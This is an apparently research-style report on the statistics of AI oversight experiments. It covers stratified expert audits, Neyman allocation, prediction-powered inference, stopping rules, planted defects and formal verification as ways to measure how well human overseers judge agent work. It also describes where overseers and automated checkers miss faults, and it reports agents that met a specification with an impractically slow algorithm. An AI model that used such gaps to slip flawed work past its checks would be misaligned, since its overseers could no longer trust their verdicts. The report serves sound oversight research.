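The paired design does not measure how accurate either protocol is. In the example with 200 disagreements, the overseers gave the same verdict under both protocols on the other 800 episodes. Accuracy would have risen from 84% to 96% if all 800 verdicts were right, but from 4% to 16% if all were wrong. An experimenter who wants to know whether non-experts have reached expert level, as Cotra proposed, also needs expert verdicts on at least a sample of the agreed episodes.

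Overseers must also judge every episode under both protocols. A person who has already seen an episode may remember it, so the experimenter will usually need different people for each protocol and should assign them at random. If several people judge each episode under each protocol, experts can skip an episode only when the share of pass verdicts is the same under both. The shares will match less often with larger groups, so experts will be able to skip fewer episodes.

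Missing verdicts can bias the comparison, especially if overseers skip the hardest episodes under one protocol. The experimenter should decide in advance how to score an overseer who answers "uncertain". The FDA advises researchers not to discard unclear test results and suggests calculating the overall results twice, once with the unclear ones counted as positive and once as negative.

The design doesn't save reviews when each protocol produces different work, as in experiments where overseers steer the agent. Gan and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with and without written guidance on the same 165 tasks. With up to 25 steps per task, the model succeeded on 20 tasks only with the guidance and on 14 only without it. The guidance therefore raised its success rate by 3.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The gain depends only on those 34 tasks, but the researchers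 could not identify them until they knew whether each run had succeeded. The checker can also pass both runs of a task when only one accomplished it.

The result is exact only if the experts are right. They may find these episodes unusually hard, since overseers disagreed about them. Expert mistakes that favour neither protocol shrink the measured gain, just as unrelated checker errors do. With 8% expert error on the reviewed episodes, a 12-point gain would appear as about 10 points.

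Expert mistakes that favour one protocol are more harmful. Suppose two protocols are each right on 100 of the 200 disagreements. If the AI assistant's argument misleads the experts on 20 episodes, they will count 120 wins for the assisted overseers and 80 for the others, which creates a false gain of four points.

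## How should a limited budget of expert reviews be spread?

If an experimenter has 1,000 episodes but can get expert verdicts on only 200, the best plan is usually to draw separate random samples from the episodes where the overseer and the checker agree and those where they disagree. If they agree on most episodes, most of the reviews should usually go to that group. Reviewing only the disagreements would overstate the overseer's accuracy. Reviewing every disagreement and a handful of agreements would avoid that bias, but the estimate could be less precise than one from a simple random sample of all the episodes.

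### How a stratified audit works

A stratified audit divides the episodes into groups and estimates the overseer's accuracy in each. One review here means one final expert verdict on an episode, however many people contribute to it. The audit has five steps:

1. Before any review, the experimenter sorts the episodes into groups, using only information that exists for all of them. The simplest grouping is by whether the overseer agrees with the checker.
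2. The experimenter decides how many reviews each group gets and draws that many episodes from it at random.
3. Experts review the drawn episodes in mixed order, without knowing an episode's group or anyone else's verdict on it.
4. The experimenter finds the share of reviewed episodes in each group on which the overseer was right, and weights it by the group's share of all episodes.
5. The experimenter reports the weighted total with an interval.

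The estimate of the overseer's accuracy is

Â = Σ W_h a_h

where W_h is group h's share of all episodes, and a_h is the share of reviewed episodes in that group on which the overseer was right.

For example, suppose the overseer and the checker agree on 820 of 1,000 episodes and disagree on 180. Experts find the overseer right on 137 of the 148 agreements they review and 12 of the 52 disputes. Weighting each group by its share of the episodes gives an estimated overseer accuracy of 0.82 × 137/148 + 0.18 × 12/52, or 80.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 149/200, or 74.5%, which is too low because disputes make up 26% of the reviews but only 18% of the episodes.

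The variance of the estimate is

Var(Â) = Σ W_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) S_h² / n_h

Here N_h is the number of episodes in the group, n_h is the number reviewed, and S_h is the group's spread, the standard deviation of its right and wrong verdicts. For a group with accuracy a, the spread is about √(a(1 − a)), which is largest when the overseer is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The factor 1 − n_h/N_h is the *finite-population correction*, which makes a group's contribution zero once experts have reviewed every episode in it.

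The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. In the example, the interval runs from 76.0% to 84.1% without the finite-population correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also gives a more conservative interval that doesn't rely on a normal approximation. For this audit, it would extend 9.8 points either way instead of 4.0.

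The random draw is essential. Without it, the 200 verdicts show only that the overseer was right on at least 149 episodes and wrong on at least 51, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 14.9% to 94.9%. The grouping matters less, because if it is uninformative, the estimate will be less precise but still unbiased.

### Where 200 reviews do the most good

The most precise split gives each group reviews in proportion to its size times its spread. This is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

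n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

where n is the total number of reviews and the sum in the denominator covers all the groups. When every verdict is either right or wrong, a group's size times its spread equals the square root of the number right times the number wrong.

In the earlier example with 60 shared errors, the overseer is right on 760 of the 820 agreed episodes and 40 of the 180 disputes, so its true accuracy is 80%. The agreed group's weight is √(760 × 60), or about 214, and the disputed group's is √(40 × 140), or about 75, so the agreed group should get 74% of the reviews.

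| How the experimenter spreads 200 reviews | Agreed episodes | Disputed episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 148 | 52 | 2.0 points |
| In proportion to group size | 164 | 36 | 2.1 points |
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 2.3 points |
| Simple random sample, no groups | About 164 | About 36 | 2.8 points |
| Every dispute first | 20 | 180 | 4.8 points |

These figures ignore the finite-population correction. With it, Neyman allocation gives 1.8 points, the simple random sample 2.5 and reviewing every dispute 4.7.

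The disputes contain most of the overseer's mistakes, but reviewing all of them leaves only 20 reviews for the 820 agreed episodes, so each of those reviews represents 41 episodes. On average, the experts would find one or two shared errors, and each would lower the accuracy estimate by 4.1 percentage points. About 22% of the time they would find none, and the experimenter would report an accuracy of 86%, the same wrong figure as from reviewing only the disputes. If they found three, the estimate would be 73.7%.

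The extra reviews of disputes gain little, because with only 52 reviews the disputed group already contributes a standard error of 1.0 point to the total. Disputes do warrant a higher review rate, but the difference should be much smaller than in the intuitive split. Neyman allocation covers 29% of disputes and 18% of agreed episodes.

Splitting the reviews in proportion to group size works almost as well as Neyman allocation and much better than a simple random sample, even though a proportional sample and a random one contain about the same mix of episodes. The number of disputes in a simple random sample varies by chance, typically by about five either way. Each extra dispute lowers the overseer's measured score by about 0.35 points, because the overseer is right on 93% of the agreed episodes and only 22% of the disputes. A stratified audit removes this source of error because the experimenter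 knows the exact size of each group.

With Neyman allocation, 200 reviews are as informative as about 385 in a simple random sample. At $122 per review of a short coding episode, doing 185 fewer reviews saves about $22,500.

### Choosing the split without knowing the answer

Neyman allocation depends on how often the overseer is right in each group, which is what the audit is meant to measure. The best split can vary a lot. If the overseer's and checker's mistakes were unrelated, as in the earlier example with 20 shared errors and 260 disputes, the best split would be 100 reviews in each group.

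One solution is to run a small pilot first. In the two-stage design in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, experts review ten items from each group, and the experimenter uses the results to divide the remaining budget. A pilot this small can mislead. Nearly half the time, ten agreed episodes would contain no shared errors. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the formula would give the agreed group no further reviews. The design prevents this by adding half a correct and half an incorrect verdict to each pilot, so ten right out of ten counts as 95%. If the pilot also found the overseer right on two of ten disputes, the agreed group would get about 127 of the remaining 180 reviews.

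The experimenter can't simply pool the pilot with the later reviews, because the pilot's results helped decide how many later reviews there would be. An unbiased estimate for each group counts the pilot episodes as themselves and uses the later sample to represent everything outside the pilot:

a_h = (X_h + (N_h − m_h) b_h) / N_h

where m_h is the number of pilot episodes in the group, X_h is the number of those on which the overseer was right, and b_h is the overseer's accuracy in the later sample.

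The experimenter should also settle the final split before the main reviews begin. *CleanScore* (2026), which gives an interval for stratified audits of benchmarks, requires experimenters to base any adjustment to the split on pilot data, not on the final results. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which updates the split as labels arrive, recommends a minimum number of reviews for every group, because a group that is small or whose labels vary little may otherwise get very few even if it matters for safety. In an oversight experiment, such a group might be the episodes that the checker passed but the overseer rejected, since the overseer may have caught a hidden failure.

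The benefit of an unequal split is often modest. In one calculation in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), AI judgements explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other. Even with this difference, using a separate sampling rate for each group reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9%. Proportional allocation is therefore a safe default when there is no pilot or earlier data.

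### Using the checker's verdict on every episode

The checker gives a verdict on all 1,000 episodes, including the 800 that experts never see. *Prediction-powered inference* uses those verdicts to make a first estimate, then corrects it with the reviewed sample. For overseer accuracy, the estimate is

Â = F + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

Here f_i is 1 if the overseer agrees with the checker on episode i and 0 otherwise, and F is the average of f_i over all episodes. The sum covers the n reviewed episodes, and y_i is 1 if the experts find the overseer right.

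In the example, F is 82%. A typical random sample of 200 episodes contains 12 shared errors, which count as −1 each, and 8 disputes on which the overseer was right, which count as +1 each. All other episodes count as zero. The correction is therefore −4/200, or −2 points, which lowers the estimate from 82% to the true accuracy of 80%. The standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 when the same sample is used without the checker.

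*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes a version of the correction that adjusts the weight given to the automated verdicts. With the best weight, about 0.7 in this example, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, the same as for a stratified audit with proportional allocation. The two methods match because they use the same information. Within the agreed group, f is 1 for every episode, so the checker's verdict can't help predict which of those episodes contain an error. An experimenter who has already grouped the episodes by agreement would gain from the correction only with more detailed information, such as an AI judge's confidence in each episode.

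A poor checker makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the result if the reviewed episodes are a random sample. In a simulation by Martinon and colleagues, 500 human labels and 1,000 automatic ones gave the same precision as about 1,100 human labels when the two kinds had a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.1, the automatic labels added almost nothing.

Martinon and colleagues also tried their software on 568 conversations from R-Judge, in which experts had marked whether an AI agent's behaviour posed a security risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every conversation, and the method used the experts' labels for only a sample. It needed substantially fewer human labels for the same precision. The saving could differ in an oversight experiment, because judging whether an agent did something risky differs from judging whether it completed its work.

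The usual intervals for these methods need at least about 50 human labels, or 50 per group in a stratified audit. With fewer, Martinon and colleagues recommend a method that repeatedly resamples the labels. The split of 148 and 52 meets this threshold, but the split with 20 agreed episodes doesn't.

### Reviewing uncertain episodes more often

*Active sampling* gives each episode its own chance of review. An episode on which an AI judge is unsure might have a 50% chance, and one on which it is confident a 10% chance. The experimenter records these probabilities and gives a reviewed episode a weight of one divided by its probability, so an episode with a 10% chance stands for ten. The estimate becomes

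Â = (1/N) Σ [f_i + (R_i/π_i)(y_i − f_i)]

where N is the total number of episodes, π_i is the chance of reviewing episode i, and R_i is 1 if experts review it and 0 otherwise. The prediction f_i can now be any estimate of whether the overseer is right, including a probability from an AI judge. Stratified auditing is close to a special case in which every episode in a group has the same chance.

An AI judge that is confident and wrong can distort the estimate. If it gives an episode a 1% chance of expert review and the review finds an error, that error counts as 100 errors, which moves the estimate by ten percentage points in a set of 1,000 episodes. If every episode has at least a 10% chance of review, one error moves the estimate by at most one point.

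In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) estimated how much grant money to US universities was for research, based on the short purpose statements in tax filings. Four automatic readers labelled 121,070 statements, and people labelled 651. In simulated reviews, a two-phase method used its first labels to estimate where the automatic readers were unreliable. At 100 labels, its typical error was 42% lower than that of sampling in proportion to the money involved. But a method that followed Neyman's rule with unadjusted predictions did worse than sampling by money. When statements had no minimum chance of review, its intervals also missed the true total too often.

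In Koomullil's sample, which was already grouped by how the automatic readers had voted, prediction-powered correction narrowed the interval by only 3%. The same predictions would have reduced the variance sevenfold in a simple random sample of statements. Expert disagreement was a larger problem than sampling error. The estimated total changed by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval, depending on whose labels were used.

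### What the October 2026 tests found

Three papers from October 2026 tested these methods on data that people had already labelled in full. The researchers hid the labels, revealed only those that a method selected, and compared the estimate with the known answer. None used agent episodes.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* used 8,000 MMLU-Pro exam questions, of which GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% correctly, stating its confidence in each answer. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and repeated a 200-label audit 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels, 2.46 points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size, and 2.41 points with a Neyman allocation based on the true spreads.

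A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than no grouping. GPT-5.5 was very confident in most of its answers, so equal allocation used most of the labels on a few small groups. Proportional allocation fixed this without needing to know the spreads.

The paper also tested using human labels to measure an AI judge's error rates and then correct the judge's overall score. Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs of judge and answering model. This method would have needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit in only six of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its score would have taken about four times as many human labels as the random audit. A judge can be accurate overall by accepting most of a strong model's answers, even if it is bad at recognising the wrong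 ones.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, studied how much each refinement adds to a simple stratified audit. They used three datasets of human preferences between AI responses, along with human checks of answers from 19 question-answering systems against the cited evidence. Their baseline divided the items into ten groups by automatic score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size.

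Most of the gain came from grouping by score. On the preference data, sampling without score groups raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%, and for one question-answering system the error almost tripled. After grouping, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. This fits the 200-review example, in which the correction gave no further improvement.

Using the automatic scores to decide which groups should get more labels was riskier. Among the 19 systems, the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores indicated that the answers in the top group were almost certainly well supported, so that group's share fell from 25 labels to five, although people had found only 77% of those answers supported. The method left too few labels for a group that looked safe, much as an experimenter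 would by reviewing only 20 agreed episodes.

The active sampling method RobustASI did better than a uniform-sampling version of itself on 18 of the 19 systems, but better than the simple stratified audit on only four. Experimenters who compare a new method only with uniform sampling could therefore easily overrate it. RobustASI also went over its budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs, because it controlled only the expected number of labels.

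When Liu and colleagues used pilot results to decide how to split the reviews and then pooled all the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. A split halfway between the pilot's and the one suggested by the automatic scores gave more accurate estimates than the score-based split alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For a team without relevant earlier labels, Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within five to ten score groups, or fewer groups if the budget is small.

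### When to stop reviewing

Ordinary intervals are valid only if the number of reviews is fixed in advance, not if the experimenter keeps reviewing until the interval is narrow enough. If the first 20 agreed episodes happen to contain no shared errors, the estimated spread of that group is zero and the interval looks very narrow, so the experimenter stops just when the estimate is too high.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the reviewer stops. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, build one by placing imaginary bets against every possible value of the quantity they want to estimate. A bet against the true value has no expected profit, so it is unlikely ever to grow large. For a 95% guarantee, the method rules out a value once a bet against it has grown 40-fold, and the remaining values form the interval.

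In the third of the October tests, Lin and colleagues combined this with active sampling. Their main dataset was 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, where companies pay for conservation partly based on which animals landowners report. The method drew more reviews from groups whose labels were predicted to be uncertain, but gave every record some chance of review. The table shows the median number of reviews needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The last column is for a simple random sample of fixed size and assumes the researcher knows the true variance.

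| Labels under review | Active sampling, stop at any time | Random sampling, stop at any time | Fixed number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 790 | 980 | 1,434 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,394 | 1,539 | 748 |
| Names in text | 281 | 293 | 119 |

An older confidence sequence needed 4,021 reviews on the wildlife data. The new method did well there because wrong labels were concentrated at certain cameras, and it could learn which ones. On the ImageNet photographs and the text, where there was less of a pattern to learn, the option to stop at any time roughly doubled the number of reviews needed.

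*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving from a method that uses several AI judges. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

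These numbers are large compared with a budget of 200 reviews. With a budget that small, an experimenter will probably do better to fix the number of reviews in advance and use them all. Stopping rules are more useful when the experimenter has thousands of episodes and can keep paying for reviews until the answer is precise enough.

### Splitting reviews between two protocols

The best split is different when the experimenter compares two protocols on the same episodes. Episodes with the same verdict under both protocols cancel out, so Neyman allocation assigns every review to the episodes where the verdicts differ.

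The earlier example had 200 disagreements among 1,000 episodes. If the budget covers only 100 reviews, a random sample of 100 disagreements measures the 12-point gain with a standard error of 1.6 points, ignoring the finite-population correction. A random sample of 100 from all episodes would contain only about 20 disagreements and have a standard error of 4.3 points.

An experimenter who wants to measure both the gain and the overseers' absolute accuracy can form groups from three verdicts (the old protocol's, the new protocol's and the checker's) and set a minimum number of reviews for each group. A split that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. In Liu and colleagues' tests, score-based allocation gave more accurate estimates than proportional allocation for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of simulated audits, compared with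 99.1% for proportional allocation.

AI judges also save less work in a comparison. Li studied this with real coding agents, comparing successive versions on SWE-bench Verified with the official tests as the reference. Let G₁ be the number of ordinary labels that one label is worth when a judge's verdicts supplement it, for estimating a single agent's success rate. For the difference between two agents with similar success rates, the corresponding figure G₂ is given by

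G₂ − 1 = (G₁ − 1)(1 − r)/(1 − q)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' outcomes on the same tasks, and q is the correlation between the judge's errors on their work. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both agents. If G₁ is 1.5, r is 0.6 and q is 0.2, then G₂ is only 1.25. Two versions of an agent usually succeed on many of the same tasks, which leaves the judge few differences to detect. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that the judges' help narrowed the interval by only 5%, which is worth about nine extra tasks.

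Correcting judges' scores with an old audit can be worse than not correcting them. When Li corrected the scores for a new agent version with error rates measured on the previous version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by J, which measures how well a judge separates right from wrong work. If J is 0.4 and the judge has become lenient enough to raise the new version's score by five points, the correction inflates that to 12.5 points. Experimenters should therefore draw their review sample from the episodes in the current experiment.

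### How the computer-use audit divided the work

In their audit of 150 failed computer-use episodes, Dong and colleagues had two AI models judge every episode and people review 104 of them. People reviewed all 74 episodes on which the models disagreed about whether the checker's verdict was right or about why the agent had failed. They also reviewed 30 of the 76 on which the models fully agreed, chosen at random within categories defined by benchmark and verdict. For the other 46, Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared answer.

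The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the episodes, so only about 11 of their 74 differences were about the verdict. The rest were about the cause of the failure, which the audit also set out to measure. An experimenter who needed only the verdicts could have had experts review those 11 episodes and used the other 93 reviews on a random sample of the 139 episodes where the models' verdicts agreed.

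The 30 reviewed agreements are the most valuable part of the design, because they are the only evidence on whether the models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can be common. In Koomullil's study of grants, three language models all differed from the human label on 3.8% of the statements. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 0.2%.

However, Dong and colleagues did not use the 30 human-reviewed labels to correct the 46 unreviewed ones. In a stratified audit, each of the 30 would represent about 2.5 episodes, so each model error among them would imply about 1.5 more among the 46. Even if people had confirmed all 30, as many as five of the 46 could plausibly be wrong, which could move the audit's 15.3% error rate by up to 3.3 points. The published interval of 10.4% to 22.0% doesn't include this uncertainty, because it treats all 150 labels as equally reliable.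 Weighting the 30 reviews would have accounted for it without any more human work.

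## Can experimenters keep only episodes whose outcome is certain?

An experimenter can use only episodes whose outcome is beyond reasonable doubt, instead of paying experts to correct a checker's verdicts. The three main ways to get such episodes are to keep only the tasks on which the checker passes a set of tests, to plant a known defect in correct work, and to choose tasks where a computer can prove that the work is correct. All three can make verdicts much more reliable. But they tend to leave out the ambiguous and unusual episodes where oversight is hardest, so a result on the remaining episodes may not hold for an agent's ordinary work.

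### Certifying tasks

Zhang and colleagues needed reliable labels to evaluate *Veritas*, their system for writing new checkers, so they first tested the official ones. For each task they prepared several attempts with an expected verdict: the reference solution, an attempt that does nothing, and damaged versions of the reference solution. For τ²-bench, they also prepared correct solutions with a harmless extra step. They then applied up to five tests, which they call gates, and certified the tasks that passed:

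1. The checker accepts the reference solution.
2. The checker accepts some attempts and rejects others, which rules out a checker that always gives the same verdict.
3. If the researchers delete one of the checker's requirements, the verdict on at least one attempt reveals the deletion. This shows that the attempts really exercise that requirement.
4. Whenever a verdict contradicts the expected one, a person decides whether the attempt or the checker is at fault.
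5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the researchers did not delete requirements or repeat the runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks certified | Main reason for losing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 89 | The checker passed a near miss or an agent that did nothing |
| SWE-bench Verified | 140 | 138 | Verdicts changed between runs |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 33 | The reference solution did not pass in the researchers' setup |
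| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 39 | The reference solution did not pass in the researchers' setup |

A team with a different setup might keep more of the Terminal-Bench and TB-Science tasks. The τ²-bench losses are harder to avoid, and they are systematic. They include all 24 airline tasks whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an experimenter who used only certified tasks could not study whether overseers can tell a justified refusal from a failure to act.

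The gates probably missed most of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found material faults in at least 16% of that benchmark, so if the 140 tasks are typical, about 23 of them are faulty, but the gates removed only two. The only correct attempt at each task was the reference patch, so a test that rejects every other correct fix would still pass all five gates. Zhang and colleagues call certification necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only the attempts they built. Experimenters could make it stricter by adding correct fixes that differ from the reference, like those that AI agents wrote for the SWE-Gym audit.

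A checker can also accept the reference solution because both contain the same mistake. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild industrial software from public specifications. One of their reference programs recorded events one cycle later than the specification's example required. The checker took its expected answers from that program, so the two agreed. The researchers noticed the error only when three AI models produced identical logs that differed from the reference program's. They also began solving each case by the method the specification prescribes, and found that this method could not reach four of the pass marks.

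Certified tasks can supply episodes that look right but are wrong. In one τ²-bench task, a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before handling her card application. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed the action that records the identity check. The conversation still shows the customer giving her date of birth and address, but the database has no record of the check, so the official checker fails the run. A checker written by an AI coding agent passed the run because the customer gave her date of birth in the conversation. An overseer who read only the conversation could easily make the same mistake.

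### Planting defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code to find out where people's reviews go wrong. Their 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks: two with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. In one task, code meant to merge overlapping class times used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merged back-to-back classes. Participants had to pass hidden checks before submitting their work, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

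The researchers recorded how far each review got in the 71 usable cases with a silent defect.

| How far the review got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but in a way that could not expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
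| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants who missed a defect had made some extra effort to check the code, but their checks could not have revealed it. Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the class-times defect in one of 12 cases and a defect in a billing task in nine of 12. They fixed 57% of the defects on the three easiest tasks and 22% on the three hardest. We can't tell from these figures how often the same people would miss an agent's natural mistakes.

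Frequent defects can also make overseers more careful than usual. Two thirds of the tasks in this study contained a defect, and participants saw their results after the first three tasks. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to go well, suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may explain some of the improvement. An experimenter can make defects rarer, but would then need more episodes. If only one episode in ten had a silent defect, getting 71 such episodes would require running 710.

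### How planted defects differ from natural ones

The best direct comparison of natural and planted bugs is *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), in which 12 AI models judged circuit designs written in the language Verilog. Forty-two designs had one version with a natural bug from an AI code generator and another with a planted bug, made by changing a single operation. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to catch because they sit in code that an AI generated to look right, while a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

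Planted bugs may also be easier to repair. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students who worked with AI-generated code in a programming course, and found that they were more likely to succeed on their next attempt when the bug was planted. But the students could see that the code had failed its tests, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed the bugs on their own.

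Other ways of planting defects can make them harder to notice than natural ones. Dissanayake and colleagues used silent defects that passed their hidden checks, and Sun and colleagues kept only altered code that passed the existing tests, so the most obvious mistakes never reached an overseer. In the Groundability study, Guo and colleagues created omissions, which left no faulty line for a reviewer to see.

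Some researchers use natural bugs that people later confirmed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents 1,800 code-review tasks based on bugs that developers found and fixed. On open-source projects, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. But the set excludes bugs that nobody has found, and the gap between the two rates suggests that AI reviewers would find those even harder to catch.

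*Tricky²* (2026) uses planted AI bugs because researchers rarely know enough about where existing code came from to collect natural ones at scale. Experimenters who run their own agent know where the code came from but still have to find the mistakes in it.

### What a planted defect leaves uncertain

Planting a defect guarantees that the altered work is faulty, but the original may have had faults too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work. If a reviewer correctly identified a fault that was already there, the scoring counted it as a false alarm.

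Such faults can be common in real software. *PROBE* (2026) had AI agents search whole code projects for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. No agent found more than 20.8% of the fixed bugs, yet a panel of AI judges confirmed most of the agents' findings as real.

Unnoticed faults can make a good overseer look too suspicious. Suppose an experimenter uses 100 unaltered episodes as correct examples, but ten contain a fault that nobody has noticed. An overseer who catches 80% of faulty work and wrongly rejects 10% of good work will reject eight of the ten faulty episodes and nine of the 90 good ones. The experimenter will record a false-alarm rate of 17% instead of 10%. If a protocol helps the overseer catch all ten faults, the recorded rate will rise to 19%, even though the overseer has improved.

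Experimenters can limit this problem by having experts review the correct examples before planting anything. They can also have a person examine every unexpected finding, as Zhang and colleagues did when a verdict contradicted the expected one.

### Proving that work is correct

A test shows how a program behaves on particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns 43 real software projects into tasks for Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The tasks contain 2,705 specifications, which are exact statements of what the functions must do. In the main version, an agent has to write the functions and prove that they satisfy every specification.

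An agent can also prove that a task is broken. A Vero specification is a statement S(f) about any possible implementation f, so "no implementation can satisfy this specification" is itself a mathematical statement:

¬∃f S(f)

If Lean accepts a proof that a specification cannot be met, nobody can complete the task as written. Vero also accepts a proof that the reference implementation violates a specification, or that specifications conflict even though each can be met alone.

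One contradiction was in a project that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding, but another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". The researchers' manual review had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved it. Across the 43 projects, these audits found 38 faulty specifications in nine projects and six groups of specifications that contradicted one another. Ye and colleagues checked each finding by hand and repaired the tasks.

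Few agent tasks allow this kind of certainty. Preparing a Vero project took several hours to a few days of human work, even with AI assistance. The collection favours code that translates easily into Lean and leaves out protocols for programs that run at the same time. Fuzzy tasks such as writing a helpful reply to a customer or a well-organised report, for which Cotra proposed sandwiching, have no complete mathematical specification.

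A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out important requirements. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which 12 small verified programs still passed their formal proofs after defects were planted in them. In Vero, three agents had to find the cheapest way to match workers to jobs. They replaced an efficient but complicated algorithm with one that tries every possible match. The replacement always gives the right answer but would be far too slow for real use, and the specifications did not mention speed.

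Failure to find a proof doesn't show that a program is wrong. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't attempt a proof for about 78% of the specifications it left unproved. To be certain that a program is wrong, the experimenter needs a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong result. The experimenter would have to exclude programs with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and these may be the hardest ones to judge.

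Even when a checker finds a counterexample, a careless pass rule can give the wrong verdict. In the software-rebuilding study, Liu and colleagues used a solver to search for inputs on which a circuit behaved differently from its design. But their rule required only 90% of cases to pass, so work with a proven error in one of 13 designs received full marks.

### When a narrower result is better

The invented experiment from earlier shows how much excluding episodes can shrink the measured gain. With 1,000 episodes, its true gain of 6 points comes from 60 corrected verdicts, all on hard episodes. If certification keeps 760 of the 800 easy episodes but only 80 of the 200 hard ones, the overseers gain 24 correct verdicts out of 840, or 2.9 points. That figure is accurate for the episodes kept, but it is less than half the gain for the whole set.

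Even so, using only the certified episodes is better than using the full set with a bad checker. With 40% checker error on the hard episodes, detecting the gain took about 25 times as many episodes as with a perfect checker. With the certified set, it takes about 2.5 times as many as with a perfect checker, counting the excluded episodes, if all the remaining verdicts are correct.

*RTLReviewBench* shows how much a few wrong labels can matter. In six of the original 120 pairs of designs, the supposedly buggy version was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator worked. These six pairs caused half of all apparent misses. Three of them also produced all the misses that gave most models an apparent miss rate of 30% to 50% on bugs from one code generator. After Mahmud removed them, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

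The experimenter can bound the effect of exclusion without labelling the excluded episodes. In the invented experiment, the two protocols give different verdicts on 36 of the 160 excluded episodes. If the new protocol were wrong on all 36, it would lose 12 correct verdicts overall, and if it were right on all of them, it would gain 60. The gain for the full set is therefore between −1.2 and 6.0 points.

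Experts could review those 36 episodes for about $4,400, at the earlier estimate of $122 each, although some of them may have no clear answer. Reviewing all 60 disagreements in the full set would cost about $7,300, so an experimenter with access to experts has little reason to exclude episodes from a simple comparison of two protocols. Excluding episodes is more useful when no experts are available or when many teams will reuse the same labels.

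Different research questions call for different episodes:

| Research question | Suitable episodes |
|---|---|
| Does a protocol help overseers judge clear-cut work? | Real episodes on certified tasks |
| At what point does a review fail? | Planted defects in work that experts have checked |
| Would overseers have caught real bugs that people found later? | Natural bugs with a confirmed fix |
| Can overseers judge work against an exact specification? | Programs with a proof or a counterexample |
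| How accurate are overseers on an agent's ordinary work? | A random sample of episodes with expert verdicts |
| How do overseers handle unclear tasks? | Episodes on which experts disagree, with each expert's verdict |

An experimenter who relies on planted defects can also include some natural ones in the same kinds of task, as Mahmud did. If a protocol improves the catch rate only for planted defects, overseers may have learned to recognize the experimenter's defects.
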